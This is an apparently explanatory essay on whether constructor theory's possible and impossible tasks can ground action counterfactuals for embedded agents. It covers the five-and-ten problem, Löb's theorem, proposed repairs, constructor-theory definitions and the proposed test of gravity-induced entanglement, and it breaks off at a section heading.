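# Can a physics of possible and impossible tasks ground counterfactuals for embedded agents?

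## Why an agent inside the world struggles to ask what would happen if it acted otherwise

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve an aim, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. In most versions of the theory, the agent should work out what would happen if it took each option, then take the one with the best result. It becomes unclear what this means when the agent is part of the world it is trying to predict, because that world already contains a fact about which option the agent will take.

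Constructor theory, a proposal in fundamental physics that David Deutsch began and developed with Chiara Marletto, holds that the laws of nature are at bottom claims about which physical transformations are possible and which are impossible. It therefore counts what could happen, as well as what does happen, among the facts about the world. An agent weighing its options seems to need facts of roughly that sort. Whether the physics can supply them depends on what the agent is missing.

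*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that live inside their environments, contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and the action she ends up taking is one more fact about it.

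The best-known mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. It assigns probabilities to all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic because the agent and the environment are two kinds of thing, joined by fixed channels for input and output.

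An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it reasons about. It is made of the same stuff as the rest of that world, and other parts of that world could in principle predict it. Even its input and output channels are hard to locate, since a large enough world may contain a second copy of the agent, making it unclear which copy's output counts as "the agent's action".

Let f(a) be how well things turn out when the agent takes action a. Alexei has to find the a that makes f(a) largest, and he can attempt this because the game gives him f. Emmy has no f, and she takes only one action in her world. To rank her options, she has to construct the missing values. Each is an action counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if the agent took a given action, including actions it will not take. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment (2020)* points out that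 when the agent's decision procedure outputs b in this situation, the agent still has to ask, while deliberating, what would happen if the procedure output c, although b is the only output it can give.

The agent must consider what would happen if it took the options it ends up rejecting, because choosing the best option means comparing it with the others. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that the main schools of decision theory differ mostly in how they construct these counterfactuals, and that little is left to disagree about once the preferences and counterfactuals are specified. In their view, no satisfactory general theory of how to construct them existed.

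### The five-and-ten problem

The construction can go badly wrong even in a very simple case. An agent that cares only about money may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. Obviously it should take the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant turn this into two short programs. The universe, U, outputs whatever the agent outputs, so taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $10. The agent, A, has the source code of both programs, including its own (a standard programming trick called quining makes this possible). Using a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, it spends a long time searching for proofs of two statements, "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x" and "if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it proves both, and the $10 if the search ends without such proofs.

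One expects the search to come up empty. If it runs long enough, it does not, and the agent always takes the $5.

The trouble enters through the word "if". In formal logic "if p then q" is a material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false. When p is false the whole statement is true, whatever q happens to be. So if the agent in fact takes the $5, it is true that if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0. It is just as true that if A outputs 10 then U outputs a million. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a more festive version: in a deterministic universe it is a true fact that a different choice would have made Santa appear. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents whose surroundings may contain predictors of them.)

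That alone does not doom the agent. It has to prove the bad conditional before it acts, and before it acts nothing seems to have made the conditional true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, closes the gap. It concerns statements of the form "if P is provable, then P is true". One might think that a decent formal system could assert this of any P at all. Löb showed that a system can prove it of a particular P only if the system can also prove P outright. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem reads

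□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's long search turns it up, and since 5 is greater than 0 the agent takes the $5.
2. Because the agent takes the $5, U outputs 5, and the first half of P is true. Because the agent does not output 10, the second half is a conditional with a false antecedent, so it is true as well.
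3. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 and 2 used only the source code of A and U, so the formal system can retrace them, and it proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Since the search is finite, a strict treatment needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The result is the same.)

None of these steps contains a mistake. P is true, and the agent does what its code prescribes. The system can also prove that if A outputs 10 then U outputs 10, since U copies A. Both conditionals about the $10 are true because A never outputs 10. The error is using a material conditional as an action counterfactual. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof, or a spurious counterfactual when no formal proofs are involved. Further thought does not correct the error, because the bad conditional leads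 the agent to avoid the one action that would have refuted it.

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the danger, and Slepnev (2012) made it concrete in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent acts on a proof from outside after checking that it is valid. A malicious proof searcher gives the agent a valid proof that leads it to take the wrong action.

The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would search for any proofs about the results of its actions, shortest first, and take the better action. In this tiny universe it would get the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly lengthen as the universe becomes harder to predict. If a more convoluted program with the same behaviour replaces U, the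 genuine proofs get longer and the agent finds a spurious one first.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traced the weak point to two steps in his line-by-line derivation that take the agent from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof". These steps work only if the agent knows a good deal about the order in which it searches for proofs. They cannot always be available, because the agent could then prove by the same route that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. So the five-and-ten argument shows that correct knowledge of its own search order can be enough to make a correct reasoner fail, not that every agent with access to its own code fails.

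The problem also depends on requiring the agent to compare actions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a 2013 workshop, Fallenstein considered an agent that acts as soon as it has proved that some action is good enough, for instance that it yields at least 7. This agent avoids the problem because it relies only on a conditional about the action it actually takes. The antecedent is true, so the conditional cannot be vacuously true. The problem returns if the agent has a fallback option that it abandons only for something provably better, because it then needs a value for the fallback even when it does not take it. Accepting any action that is good enough avoids this, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and an agent with a threshold of 4 may take the $5 instead of the $10.

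Demski and Garrabrant say explicitly that self-predicting agents are an illustration, and nobody in this literature expects advanced machines to choose the smaller sum. The example shows that confusion about consequences appears even when an agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose $10 over $5. People make this choice easily. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may have strange ideas about the alternative ("I'd have to be blind!"), but those ideas still rank the $5 lower, so they do no harm. A formal agent can do the reverse, taking the $5 while holding equally strange beliefs about the $10, with nothing to correct it.

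### Repairs that leave difficulties

Most practical agents deal in probabilities, and there the trouble looks different. A natural way to value an option A is to ask how likely each outcome B is, given that the agent takes A. In the version of the survey's decision-theory chapter that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put online, the formula for an action the agent knows it will not take comes out as

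P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0.

In theory, an agent can easily be certain of its own action. Standard Bayesian models assign probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code also knows what it will do. Access to the code is a plausible assumption for artificial agents. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski expects that powerful AI systems will be able to access their own source code or neural weights.

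One common reply is that a real agent is never quite certain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this reply for agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. To keep the conditional probabilities defined, the researchers assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history has a probability above zero. They note that including one completely random universe among the agent's hypotheses is enough to ensure this. The assumption removes the 0/0 but does not make the resulting forecasts sensible. It follows from the paper's updating rule that if every other hypothesis excludes an action, conditioning on that action moves all belief onto the random universe, so the agent's forecast of what would happen if it took that action is noise.

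The problem is worse when an agent would take an action only for some rare reason. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it has probably gone insane and will suffer the consequences, so going right looks terrible and the agent keeps left. If this is its only reason for keeping left, the agent has confused what would make it go right with what going right would cause. Mild doubt also does little to help a proof-based agent. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work within the case it considers 95% likely.

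One remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with a small probability ε regardless of its estimates. Over many similar games, this gives it real data about options it would otherwise neglect. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows why these data matter. It considers an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 using a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of betting market among simple traders. A rich trader can bet that taking the $10 would pay badly, using contracts that are void unless the agent takes it. The bet lowers the price, so the agent takes the $5, the contracts are voided, and the trader can repeat the bet next round at no loss. Exploration forces some of those contracts to be settled, and the agent then converges to taking the $10 in all but a small fraction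 of rounds.

An agent that explores at random will, if it makes many decisions, eventually take a disastrous action on purpose. Garrabrant thinks a larger flaw is that an exploring agent can take the same action by calculation or by chance, and the consequences may differ. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. Stealing during random exploration might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer cannot foresee the theft or sees no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But the applicant would lose the job if it had a settled disposition to steal. Its exploratory thefts therefore teach it what happens when it steals unpredictably, but mislead it about what would happen if stealing were its policy. Exploration also works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can conclude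 that what it learned applies only to exploration, and leave the rest of its behavior unchanged.

A more radical repair keeps the agent from knowing its own action at all. Slepnev's 2011 agent, based on an idea of Vladimir Nesov's, begins with a rule Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe": if the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. A sound system proves only truths, so it can never prove that the agent will not take an action. This blocks spurious proofs that rely on "I won't do that anyway." As a result, the agent has a definite best action even in a deterministic universe, which is the action the formal system proves to be best, if there is one.

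Benson-Tilsen then proved that, for agents of this simple kind, if only the actions and possible outcomes are known, the only search order that guarantees the best action is to look first, for every action, for a proof that it leads to the best outcome. This is equivalent to playing chicken. He was not happy with the result. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. The natural analogue for probabilities, taking any action that has probability 0, may only raise those probabilities to infinitesimal values. The agent also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement has a proof, and no physical machine can be one.

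A simpler approach is to withhold an agent's source code from the part of it that proves things. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observed that this works by restoring the separation between the decision process and everything else, which an embedded agent lacks. Another approach uses proof length to distinguish genuine conditionals from empty ones, counting a conditional as empty if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its antecedent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this use of proof length. Slepnev had already conceded in 2011 that nobody could say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one.

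Anyone who hears the five-and-ten problem from the outside can easily tell what taking the $10 would have paid. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that this is because whoever states the problem has already separated the agent from the world, so one can substitute a different agent and see how it does. An embedded agent has to make that separation from within the world, and it cannot observe its own functional relationship to the world. They also consider the possibility that counterfactuals are subjective and agents simply invent them. That may be true, but it would not explain why some invented counterfactuals reliably lead to the $10 and others to the $5.

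### Five tests

These failures suggest five tests for any account of action counterfactuals, though none of the cited authors presents them in this form.

1. *It says what the options are.* Soares and Fallenstein ask what actions a deterministic procedure "could have taken", given that it will take exactly one, and then set the question aside and assume a list. The list carries a lot of weight. They describe a program that always outputs "Low" and ask what it means to wonder what would happen if it chose "High", or whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent too.

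2. *It gives each option a definite outcome.* Conditioning on an action of probability zero gives no outcome. The material conditional errs the other way and attaches every outcome to an action the agent does not take. An account passes if it yields one outcome per option, or one set of odds where chance is involved, and if that outcome is what the action would bring about and not a clue to what might have caused it.

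3. *It survives the agent's knowledge of itself.* The $10 bill is worth $10 whether or not the agent has worked out that it will leave the bill on the table. An account fails if the value of an option collapses once the agent can predict its own choice, or if it holds up only because the agent may not look.

4. *It handles copies and predictors.* The interviewer who reads source code is a mild case. In Newcomb's problem a predictor has filled boxes with money according to its forecast of the agent's choice, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma the other player runs the same program as the agent. An account has to settle whether the forecast, or the twin's move, varies along with the action under consideration.

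5. *The agent can compute with it.* An embedded agent is smaller than its world and has no oracle. Soares and Fallenstein excuse the oracle in their own proposal on the ground that they are defining the best choice and not writing software, which is fair. A definition may therefore fail this test and still be correct, but an agent that has to act needs at least an approximation it can run.

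## What constructor theory says: tasks, constructors and the possible

Emmy needs values for actions she will not take, and physics in its usual form gives her little help. Its laws of motion determine a system's later states from its state at one time. Applied to the whole world, they give one course of events, in which Emmy takes one action. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) calls this the prevailing conception of fundamental physics, in which the world is made of elementary constituents, and its initial state and laws of motion determine everything afterwards. The basic distinction in this conception is between what happens and what does not.

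The basic principle of constructor theory is that one can express all other laws of physics entirely as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why (Deutsch and Marletto, 2014, *Constructor Theory of Information*). Deutsch thinks that without the "why", a complete list of possible and impossible transformations would be unintelligible as a theory of nature.

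His example is a supposed perpetual motion machine. One explanation for its failure is that a certain axle exerts too small a torque on a wheel. Another is that the machine would violate a conservation law. Both are true, but an inventor who understands only the first may waste years fitting better axles and wheels. The conservation law rules out every version of the machine, including those not yet designed.

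Laws of motion can hide this difference. An isolated crystal keeps both its total energy and the arrangement of its atoms, and if physics only describes what happens to the crystal, the two facts look alike. They differ in what could be done to the crystal, since suitable equipment could rearrange the atoms without changing the energy, but nothing could change the energy without drawing on some other resource. Deutsch adds that conservation of energy, as physicists usually state it, does not exclude perpetual motion. It requires only that whatever one system gains another loses, so a machine could supply energy for ever while its own energy sank without limit. To exclude that, physicists need the further fact that energy has a lowest value. In constructor theory a single statement covers the case: every transformation that would change the total energy of the things it acts on is impossible.

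Statements of this kind are principles, or laws about laws. They constrain theories such as quantum mechanics and relativity, which Deutsch calls subsidiary theories. A subsidiary theory specifies which systems and states exist and which transformations it forbids. Physicists can test the principles only through these subsidiary theories.

Constructor theorists use the word "counterfactual" for a claim that something is possible or impossible. Decision theorists use it for a claim about what would happen if an agent acted differently, so "possibility statement" is a safer name for the first kind of claim.

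### Tasks and the devices that perform them

Deutsch and Marletto (2026), in *Constructor theory of time*, a paper from June 2026, give the current definitions. A substrate is a physical system on which a transformation acts. An attribute is a set of the substrate's possible states. A task is an ordered pair of attributes, an input x and an output y, on a substrate P:

x → y on P.

The programme's website, Constructor Theory, illustrates this with a die. The die is the substrate, and it has six states, one for each number its upturned face can show. "Showing 3" is an attribute containing one state, and "showing an odd number" is an attribute containing three. Changing the die from showing 3 to showing 4 is a task, written {3→4}.

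Earlier papers allow a task to be a whole set of such pairs. Deutsch's example is

{p→q, q→r, q→s},

where p, q, r and s are states of some substrate. A device capable of this task must produce q whenever it receives p. When it receives q it may produce either r or s. If it receives anything else, including r or s, it may do whatever it likes; on the website, a device for {3→4} that receives a die showing 6 is free to turn it into a garden gnome.

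Adding a pair with a new input therefore makes a task harder, while adding another permitted output for an existing input makes it easier. Deutsch uses this to express the chemical fact that three molecules of hydrogen and one of nitrogen cannot yield three or more molecules of ammonia. He treats three molecules, four, and every higher number as permitted outputs of a single task, and says that this task is impossible. A device that could make exactly three, for example, could perform the task, so the task's impossibility rules out every case.

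A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and keep its ability to cause it again. Catalysts, enzymes and heat engines come close. Keeping the ability is a stricter condition than it may seem, as Deutsch shows with a machine whose battery runs down on its Nth run:

1. After run N the machine can no longer perform the task, so it is not a constructor for it.
2. A constructor must still be a constructor after performing its task. The machine performs run N and fails to be one afterwards, so it was not a constructor before run N either.
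3. The same reasoning applies to run N−1, then to the run before that, and so on back to the start. The machine never was a constructor for the task.

The remedy is to count the battery among the substrates. The rest of the machine may then be a constructor for a related task, which takes the original input plus a sufficiently charged battery and whose output includes a battery with less charge. A task must list everything it uses up and all unavoidable waste, so that the constructor and its substrates together form an isolated system. For example, lifting a die off a table is impossible without a supply of energy but possible if the task includes draining a charged battery. Where the resources do not matter, the 2014 paper calls a task "possible with side-effects" if it is possible in combination with some other task on a generic, naturally occurring substrate.

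Every real device makes errors and wears out, so physicists cannot define a possible task as one that some actual device performs flawlessly. Deutsch and Marletto distinguish accuracy, which is how close the output of a single run comes to the specified one, from reliability, which is how well the device maintains that accuracy over repeated use. A task is impossible if the laws of physics set a limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably devices can perform it. Otherwise it is possible, which means only that there is an endless sequence of possible devices that come ever closer to perfection. These devices need not resemble one another or converge on a final design. In the 2026 paper, "constructor" means the fictitious ideal device at the end of this sequence.

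Every task is either possible or impossible, and a possible task need never be performed. Deutsch defends this sharp division by supposing that, in the whole history of the universe, nothing ever performs some task with more than 99% accuracy. If that is only because nobody knew how or could afford to, it is an accident, and the task may still be possible. If some obstacle would have remained whatever anyone knew or did, then a statement of that obstacle is a law of nature, and the task is impossible.

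A task can also be impossible when the laws of motion allow the corresponding event. Violaris's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2024), gives the example of all the particles in an isolated room moving into one corner. The laws permit this trajectory, but the task is impossible because no device can bring it about reliably and repeatedly without some irreducible change to its surroundings. "Possible" in constructor theory therefore differs from "consistent with the laws of motion", which is the sense used by a philosopher who treats possible worlds as the histories that those laws permit.

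Deutsch also counts a task as impossible if nothing could ever build a device for it from naturally occurring resources, even if such a device could go on existing. A device must give some measurable sign that it has finished. Without this condition, a computer could "decide" an undecidable question by alternating between yes and no forever, since it would display the right answer half the time.

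A task does not specify what happens while it is performed or how long that takes. The laws of constructor theory do not refer to time, and the main purpose of the 2026 paper is to recover durations from the behaviour of timers.

### Combining tasks

Two tasks can be combined in parallel, with each acting on its own substrate, or in series, with the second acting on the first task's output. Larger networks are built in the same two ways. Deutsch calls a network regular if the outputs of the task at the start of each link are the permitted inputs of the task at its end. The 2014 definition also excludes loops, because a substrate that travels round a loop is a constructor.

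The composition principle, the first law Deutsch proposes for the theory, is that every regular network of possible tasks is itself a possible task. If it holds, a plan is possible when each step is possible and leaves things as the next one requires. The principle is still a conjecture, and Deutsch allows that it may be only an approximation in this form. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, point out that it constrains other theories. For instance, laws of motion that limited how deeply a computer could nest one procedure inside another would violate it.

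The converse is false, because a possible task can have impossible parts. Raising the energy of one object with no other change is impossible, and so is lowering the energy of another, but doing both at once by equal amounts may be possible. Whether the combined task is possible depends on its net effect, and a device that achieves that effect need not perform the parts separately.

The 2026 paper applies composition to two possible tasks, a→b and c→d, where no state in b is also in c. No output of the first task can be an input to the second, so the combination has no permitted inputs or outputs. Deutsch and Marletto call it the null task and infer that it must be possible. A device that performs it acts on nothing and only has to pass from "starting" through "running" to "finished", so it is a timer. The inference needs a broader composition principle than the 2012 version, which covers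 only networks where the outputs of one task can be inputs to the next.

Combining tasks on separate substrates makes sense only if each substrate has a state of its own. The theory ensures this with a principle of locality adapted from Einstein. The principle requires that any two substrates can be described so that the state of the pair is the ordered pair (x, y) of their individual states, and a transformation of the first substrate alone can change x but never y. Deutsch and Marletto argue that quantum theory has a formulation, the Heisenberg picture, that satisfies this principle, although entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles give correlated results, is often considered a counterexample.

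### Why a possible task can have an impossible reverse

Swapping the inputs and outputs of a task gives its transpose. The transpose of {p→q, q→r, q→s} is {q→p, r→q, s→q}. The known laws of motion hold equally well in either direction of time, so one might expect the transpose of a possible task to be possible too.

Everyday experience suggests otherwise. In *Emergence of Constructor-based Irreversibility in Quantum Systems*, Marletto, Vedral and colleagues (2020) recall James Joule's experiment, in which a stirrer can heat a volume of water but cannot cool it. Physicists usually reconcile such facts with reversible laws using averages and probabilities. Constructor theorists want an exact statement that some tasks are possible while their transposes are impossible, and they have to show that this is compatible with reversible laws.

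Violaris and Marletto (2022), in *The irreversibility cost of purifying Szilard's engine*, do this by building a model of a constructor inside quantum theory. Take a machine C and a substrate S, and let a fixed unitary operator U describe their interaction. (A unitary operator is the kind of reversible rule by which isolated quantum systems change.) The task is to turn the substrate from ρₓ into ρ_y. These are density operators, which describe a quantum system considered on its own, whatever its entanglement with other things. The machine states that can perform the task once form the set

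Σ₁ = { ρ_C : tr_C[ U(ρ_C ⊗ ρₓ)U† ] = ρ_y }.

This means that if the machine, in state ρ_C, interacts with a substrate in state ρₓ, and we then disregard the machine (the operation tr_C), the substrate is in state ρ_y.

A machine that works once may be useless afterwards. So let Σ₂ contain the states that perform the task and leave the machine in a state in Σ₁, let Σ₃ contain those that leave it in Σ₂, and so on. A state in Σₙ can perform the task n times in a row, and each set lies inside the one before. The constructor states are the limit of this sequence as n goes to infinity. If the task is possible, that limit contains at least one state. A machine whose battery lasts for exactly N runs starts in a state that is in Σ_N but not in Σ_(N+1), so that state is not in the limit.

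A simple example uses qubits, quantum systems with two basic states, 0 and 1. A controlled-NOT gate flips a target qubit if a control qubit is in state 1 and otherwise leaves the target unchanged. The gate and a control qubit in state 1 together form a constructor for turning 0 into 1. The control stays in state 1, so it can be reused on any number of targets. Real gates and control qubits are imperfect, but quantum theory sets no limit on how far engineers can reduce the errors, so the task is possible.

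A constructor must remain within the set of states in which it can still perform its task, but it need not return to exactly the same state each time. Violaris says this distinguishes it from a catalyst in quantum thermodynamics, which must return to its original state or very close to it.

Suppose the machine has performed its task on n substrates. The interaction may have left it entangled with all of them. Because U is reversible, running it backwards on the machine and substrates together restores the original inputs. But a constructor for the transpose task must work on any substrate in state ρ_y, including one that has never interacted with the machine. Such a substrate lacks the correlations created by the original interaction, and without them the reversed interaction will not in general produce ρₓ.

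This argument removes the reason for thinking that a possible task must have a possible transpose, but it does not show that any particular transpose is impossible. Both papers use the quantum homogenizer as a concrete case. This is a machine of N identical qubits that interact one after another with a substrate qubit. Each interaction is a partial swap, which moves the substrate a little closer to the state of the machine's qubits and slightly disturbs them. For a single use, a machine with enough qubits can bring the substrate as close as one likes to the target state.

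Whether the machine can keep performing its task depends on whether it is turning pure states into mixed ones or the reverse. A pure state is as definite as quantum theory permits, and a maximally mixed state is the quantum counterpart of an unobserved fair coin toss. The machine's relative deterioration is its error divided by a measure of how well it has preserved its original state. When the interactions are weak, this ratio tends to zero for turning pure states into mixed ones and grows without limit for turning mixed states into pure ones. An experiment with single photons and a machine of three qubits agreed with the prediction.

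The result shows only that the mixed-to-pure task "need not be possible", because one kind of machine wears out too fast but another kind might not. The two groups also take their limits in different orders. Marletto and colleagues fix the accuracy and let the number of uses go to infinity, while Violaris first lets the machine grow without limit and then counts the uses. The 2026 definition seems closer to Violaris's order, since it uses an endless sequence of improving devices and allows each one to wear out eventually as long as a better one is possible.

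### Information as a matter of what is possible

The theory's best-developed application is a definition of information. Information was already a counterfactual concept, since an object carries a message only if it could have been in a different state. In Edge's *Formulating Science in Terms of Possible and Impossible Tasks*, Marletto gives the example of a flag, which carries information only if one can swap it for a flag of another colour and signal with the two. A complete account of the flag's actual history would not include the possibility of that swap.

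Deutsch and Marletto define it through tasks. Let X be a set of two or more attributes of a substrate that do not overlap. X is an information variable if two kinds of task are possible, with side-effects allowed:

- *Every permutation of X.* For a bit with attributes 0 and 1, these are {0→0, 1→1}, which leaves everything alone, and {0→1, 1→0}, which swaps the two.
- *Copying.* Given the original and a second substrate in some fixed blank state, a device must leave both with the original's attribute. For a bit whose blank state is 0, the task is {(0,0)→(0,0), (1,0)→(1,1)}.

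An information medium is a substrate with at least one information variable. It holds a piece of classical information if it has one of that variable's attributes and it was possible to give it any of the others.

A single device must perform each of these tasks on every attribute in the set without being told which attribute it is receiving. This is a stronger requirement than having a suitable device for each attribute. The 2026 paper gives an example from quantum theory. For any line in space, some device can reverse a spin that points either way along it. But no single device can do this for every line without being told which line the spin lies along, because it would violate unitarity.

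The definition also avoids a circularity in older theories of information. Those theories call two states distinguishable if a measuring instrument ends up in different states after encountering them, but the instrument's states must themselves be distinguishable. Deutsch and Marletto instead call a set of attributes distinguishable if some possible task turns them into the attributes of an information variable. Information variables are defined in terms of permuting and copying, so the definition of distinguishability rests on those tasks.

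Quantum systems fit the same scheme. Two orthogonal states of a qubit, such as 0 and 1, form an information variable, and so does another orthogonal pair measured along a different axis, but copying all four states is impossible. Deutsch and Marletto use the term superinformation medium for a medium with two information variables whose union is not an information variable. From this one impossibility they derive several odd features of quantum theory, including the disturbance that measurement causes.

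The definitions alone do not guarantee that information can pass from one kind of medium to another, such as from ink to a nerve cell. Constructor theory therefore conjectures a further law, the interoperability principle. It states that if two substrates are information media, the pair is also an information medium, whose information variable consists of all combinations of the attributes in their two information variables. Copying information from one medium to any other with enough capacity is then a possible task.

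If this account is right, an ordinary physical property of a flag depends on transformations the flag may never undergo, and includes the fact that someone could have raised a different flag. The definition doesn't determine what the ship across the bay would have done on seeing that different flag.

### What a task leaves out

Three features of the definitions will matter when the transformations in question are the actions of an agent.

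A task is specified without reference to its constructor. The programme's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares this with thermodynamics, where one can rule out perpetual motion machines and draw conclusions from that without describing any particular machine. Deutsch and Marletto do not discuss the five-and-ten problem, but their rule applies to it. Moving a $10 bill from a table into a wallet is a task, but Emmy moving it is not, because the specification would then name the constructor.

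A task specifies only intrinsic attributes, which do not refer to any other particular object, so it includes no names or places. In Deutsch's example, converting the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself is not a task, but converting *a structure of that specification* into toy models and waste products, with a specified source of energy, is one. Relations can still be included by enlarging the substrate. For example, the distance between two objects is an intrinsic attribute of the pair, though not of either object. Two exact duplicates of a substrate therefore fall under exactly the same tasks, and a task can single out one duplicate only by including something that differs in that duplicate's surroundings.

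The theory also requires a specific kind of determinism. In the words of the 2026 paper, whatever transformation a device would effect on an object in a given state, it would also effect on "any other object of the same constitution in the same state". This is consistent with the task {p→q, q→r, q→s}, which allows a device that receives q to produce either r or s. One device may turn q into r every time and another may turn q into s every time, and both are capable of the task.

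Probability therefore has no exact place in the fundamental laws. A task is possible only if better devices could push the failure rate as close to zero as one likes, so a device that succeeds nine times out of ten does not show whether the task is possible. For quantum measurements, whose results nobody can predict, constructor theorists state the laws in terms of density operators and treat probabilities as emerging at a higher level, under conditions that Marletto has worked out.

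The determinism requirement is a conditional. It specifies what a device would do to an object if it received one in a certain state, but not whether the device ever receives one.

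## Whether possibility can be a basic physical fact: objections from physicists and philosophers

Emmy never performs the actions she rejects, so even a complete history of her world does not include them. In constructor theory, a task can be possible even if nothing ever performs it, so the theory seems to supply facts that the history lacks. Some physicists reply that these facts only repeat what the laws of motion already imply. Some philosophers deny that facts about possibility are basic, while others agree that they are basic but see no reason to formulate them in terms of tasks.

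### What the theory adds to known physics

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder reviewed Marletto's popular book *The Science of Can and Can't* for *Nautilus*. She found the general idea promising, but wrote that the theory had stayed "notoriously vague" since Deutsch proposed it, and that the book did not explain how anyone would work with it. She also denied that physics neglects counterfactuals, since probabilistic weather forecasts involve claims about what could have happened under different initial conditions, and calculations of how galaxies form filaments involve claims about other distributions of matter.

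Her examples keep the law of motion and vary the starting point. They are closer to "if the pressure had been lower, it would have rained" than to "no machine can create energy", which is the kind of claim Marletto means. Marletto does not think such claims are new to physics either. In *Chiara Marletto on Constructor Theory, Physics, and Possibility*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, she said that thermodynamics and other branches had long used them informally, and that she wants to use them systematically. The dispute is therefore about whether starting from possibility statements achieves anything that starting from laws of motion does not. Carroll puts the burden on constructor theorists to produce advances that everyone can recognise as solving a puzzle.

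Their best candidate so far is an experiment on gravity.

### Entanglement through gravity

Physicists do not know whether gravity obeys quantum theory. In 2017 Sougato Bose's group and, separately, Marletto and Vedral proposed a way to test whether it does.

1. Place two tiny masses near each other, each in a superposition of two positions, left and right. Together they have four combinations of positions.
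2. The distance d between the masses differs from one combination to another, and so does their gravitational energy. If gravity is quantum, then over a time t it shifts the phase of each combination (its place in the cycle of a wave) by φ = GM²t/ħd, where M is each mass, G is Newton's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
3. Because the shift depends on the distance between the masses, it is not the sum of one part for each mass. The masses become entangled.
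4. Bring the two paths of each mass back together and look for correlations between the masses.

Aziz and Howl (2025) give the figures for Bose's version in *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement*. Each mass is about 10⁻¹⁴ kg, its two positions are about 0.1 mm apart, the closest approach between the masses is 0.2 mm, and the superposition has to last about 2 seconds. These values give a phase of roughly 0.6 radians for the closest pair of positions, which is large enough to matter. The apparatus would need a vacuum of about 10⁻¹⁵ pascals, since collisions with gas molecules destroy the superposition.

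Nobody had performed the experiment when Marletto and colleagues reviewed the tests of constructor theory in June 2026. A team led by Jonathan Jones has simulated it with the magnetic states of atomic nuclei, using one qubit in the role of gravity and adding noise until that qubit behaved like a classical bit. The simulation tests the reasoning on a system that physicists already know to be quantum, so it provides no evidence about gravity. *White paper* (October 2026) proposes a matter-wave interferometer for the real experiment, and *Millimetre-scale experiments can test the quantum nature of spacetime* (November 2026) argues for experiments at that scale.

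Constructor theory bears on what a positive result would mean. A system is classical, in the sense used here, if one can measure all its properties together to any accuracy. Marletto and Vedral proved that a classical system cannot entangle two quantum objects that interact only with it and not directly with each other. If it could, it would be possible to copy states that cannot be copied. So if gravity is the only link between the masses and they become entangled, gravity is not classical.

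Quantum theorists already had a similar result, but it assumed that the formalism of quantum theory can describe the go-between, which is in doubt for gravity. Marletto and Vedral's theorem replaces that assumption with constructor theory's principles of locality and interoperability. This is the clearest case in which reasoning about tasks has produced a result that would be hard to derive from laws of motion, because there are no settled laws of motion for gravity and quantum matter together.

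The experiment is a weak test of the principles, though. Linearised quantum gravity, the standard low-energy theory, already predicts the entanglement without constructor theory, as do string theory and loop quantum gravity. Marletto and colleagues say that a positive result would "indirectly" corroborate interoperability. If a careful experiment found no entanglement, it could not by itself distinguish between the three explanations they list: gravity may be classical, it may be quantum in a way that current theories fail to describe, or one of the two principles may be false.

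### The dispute over classical gravity

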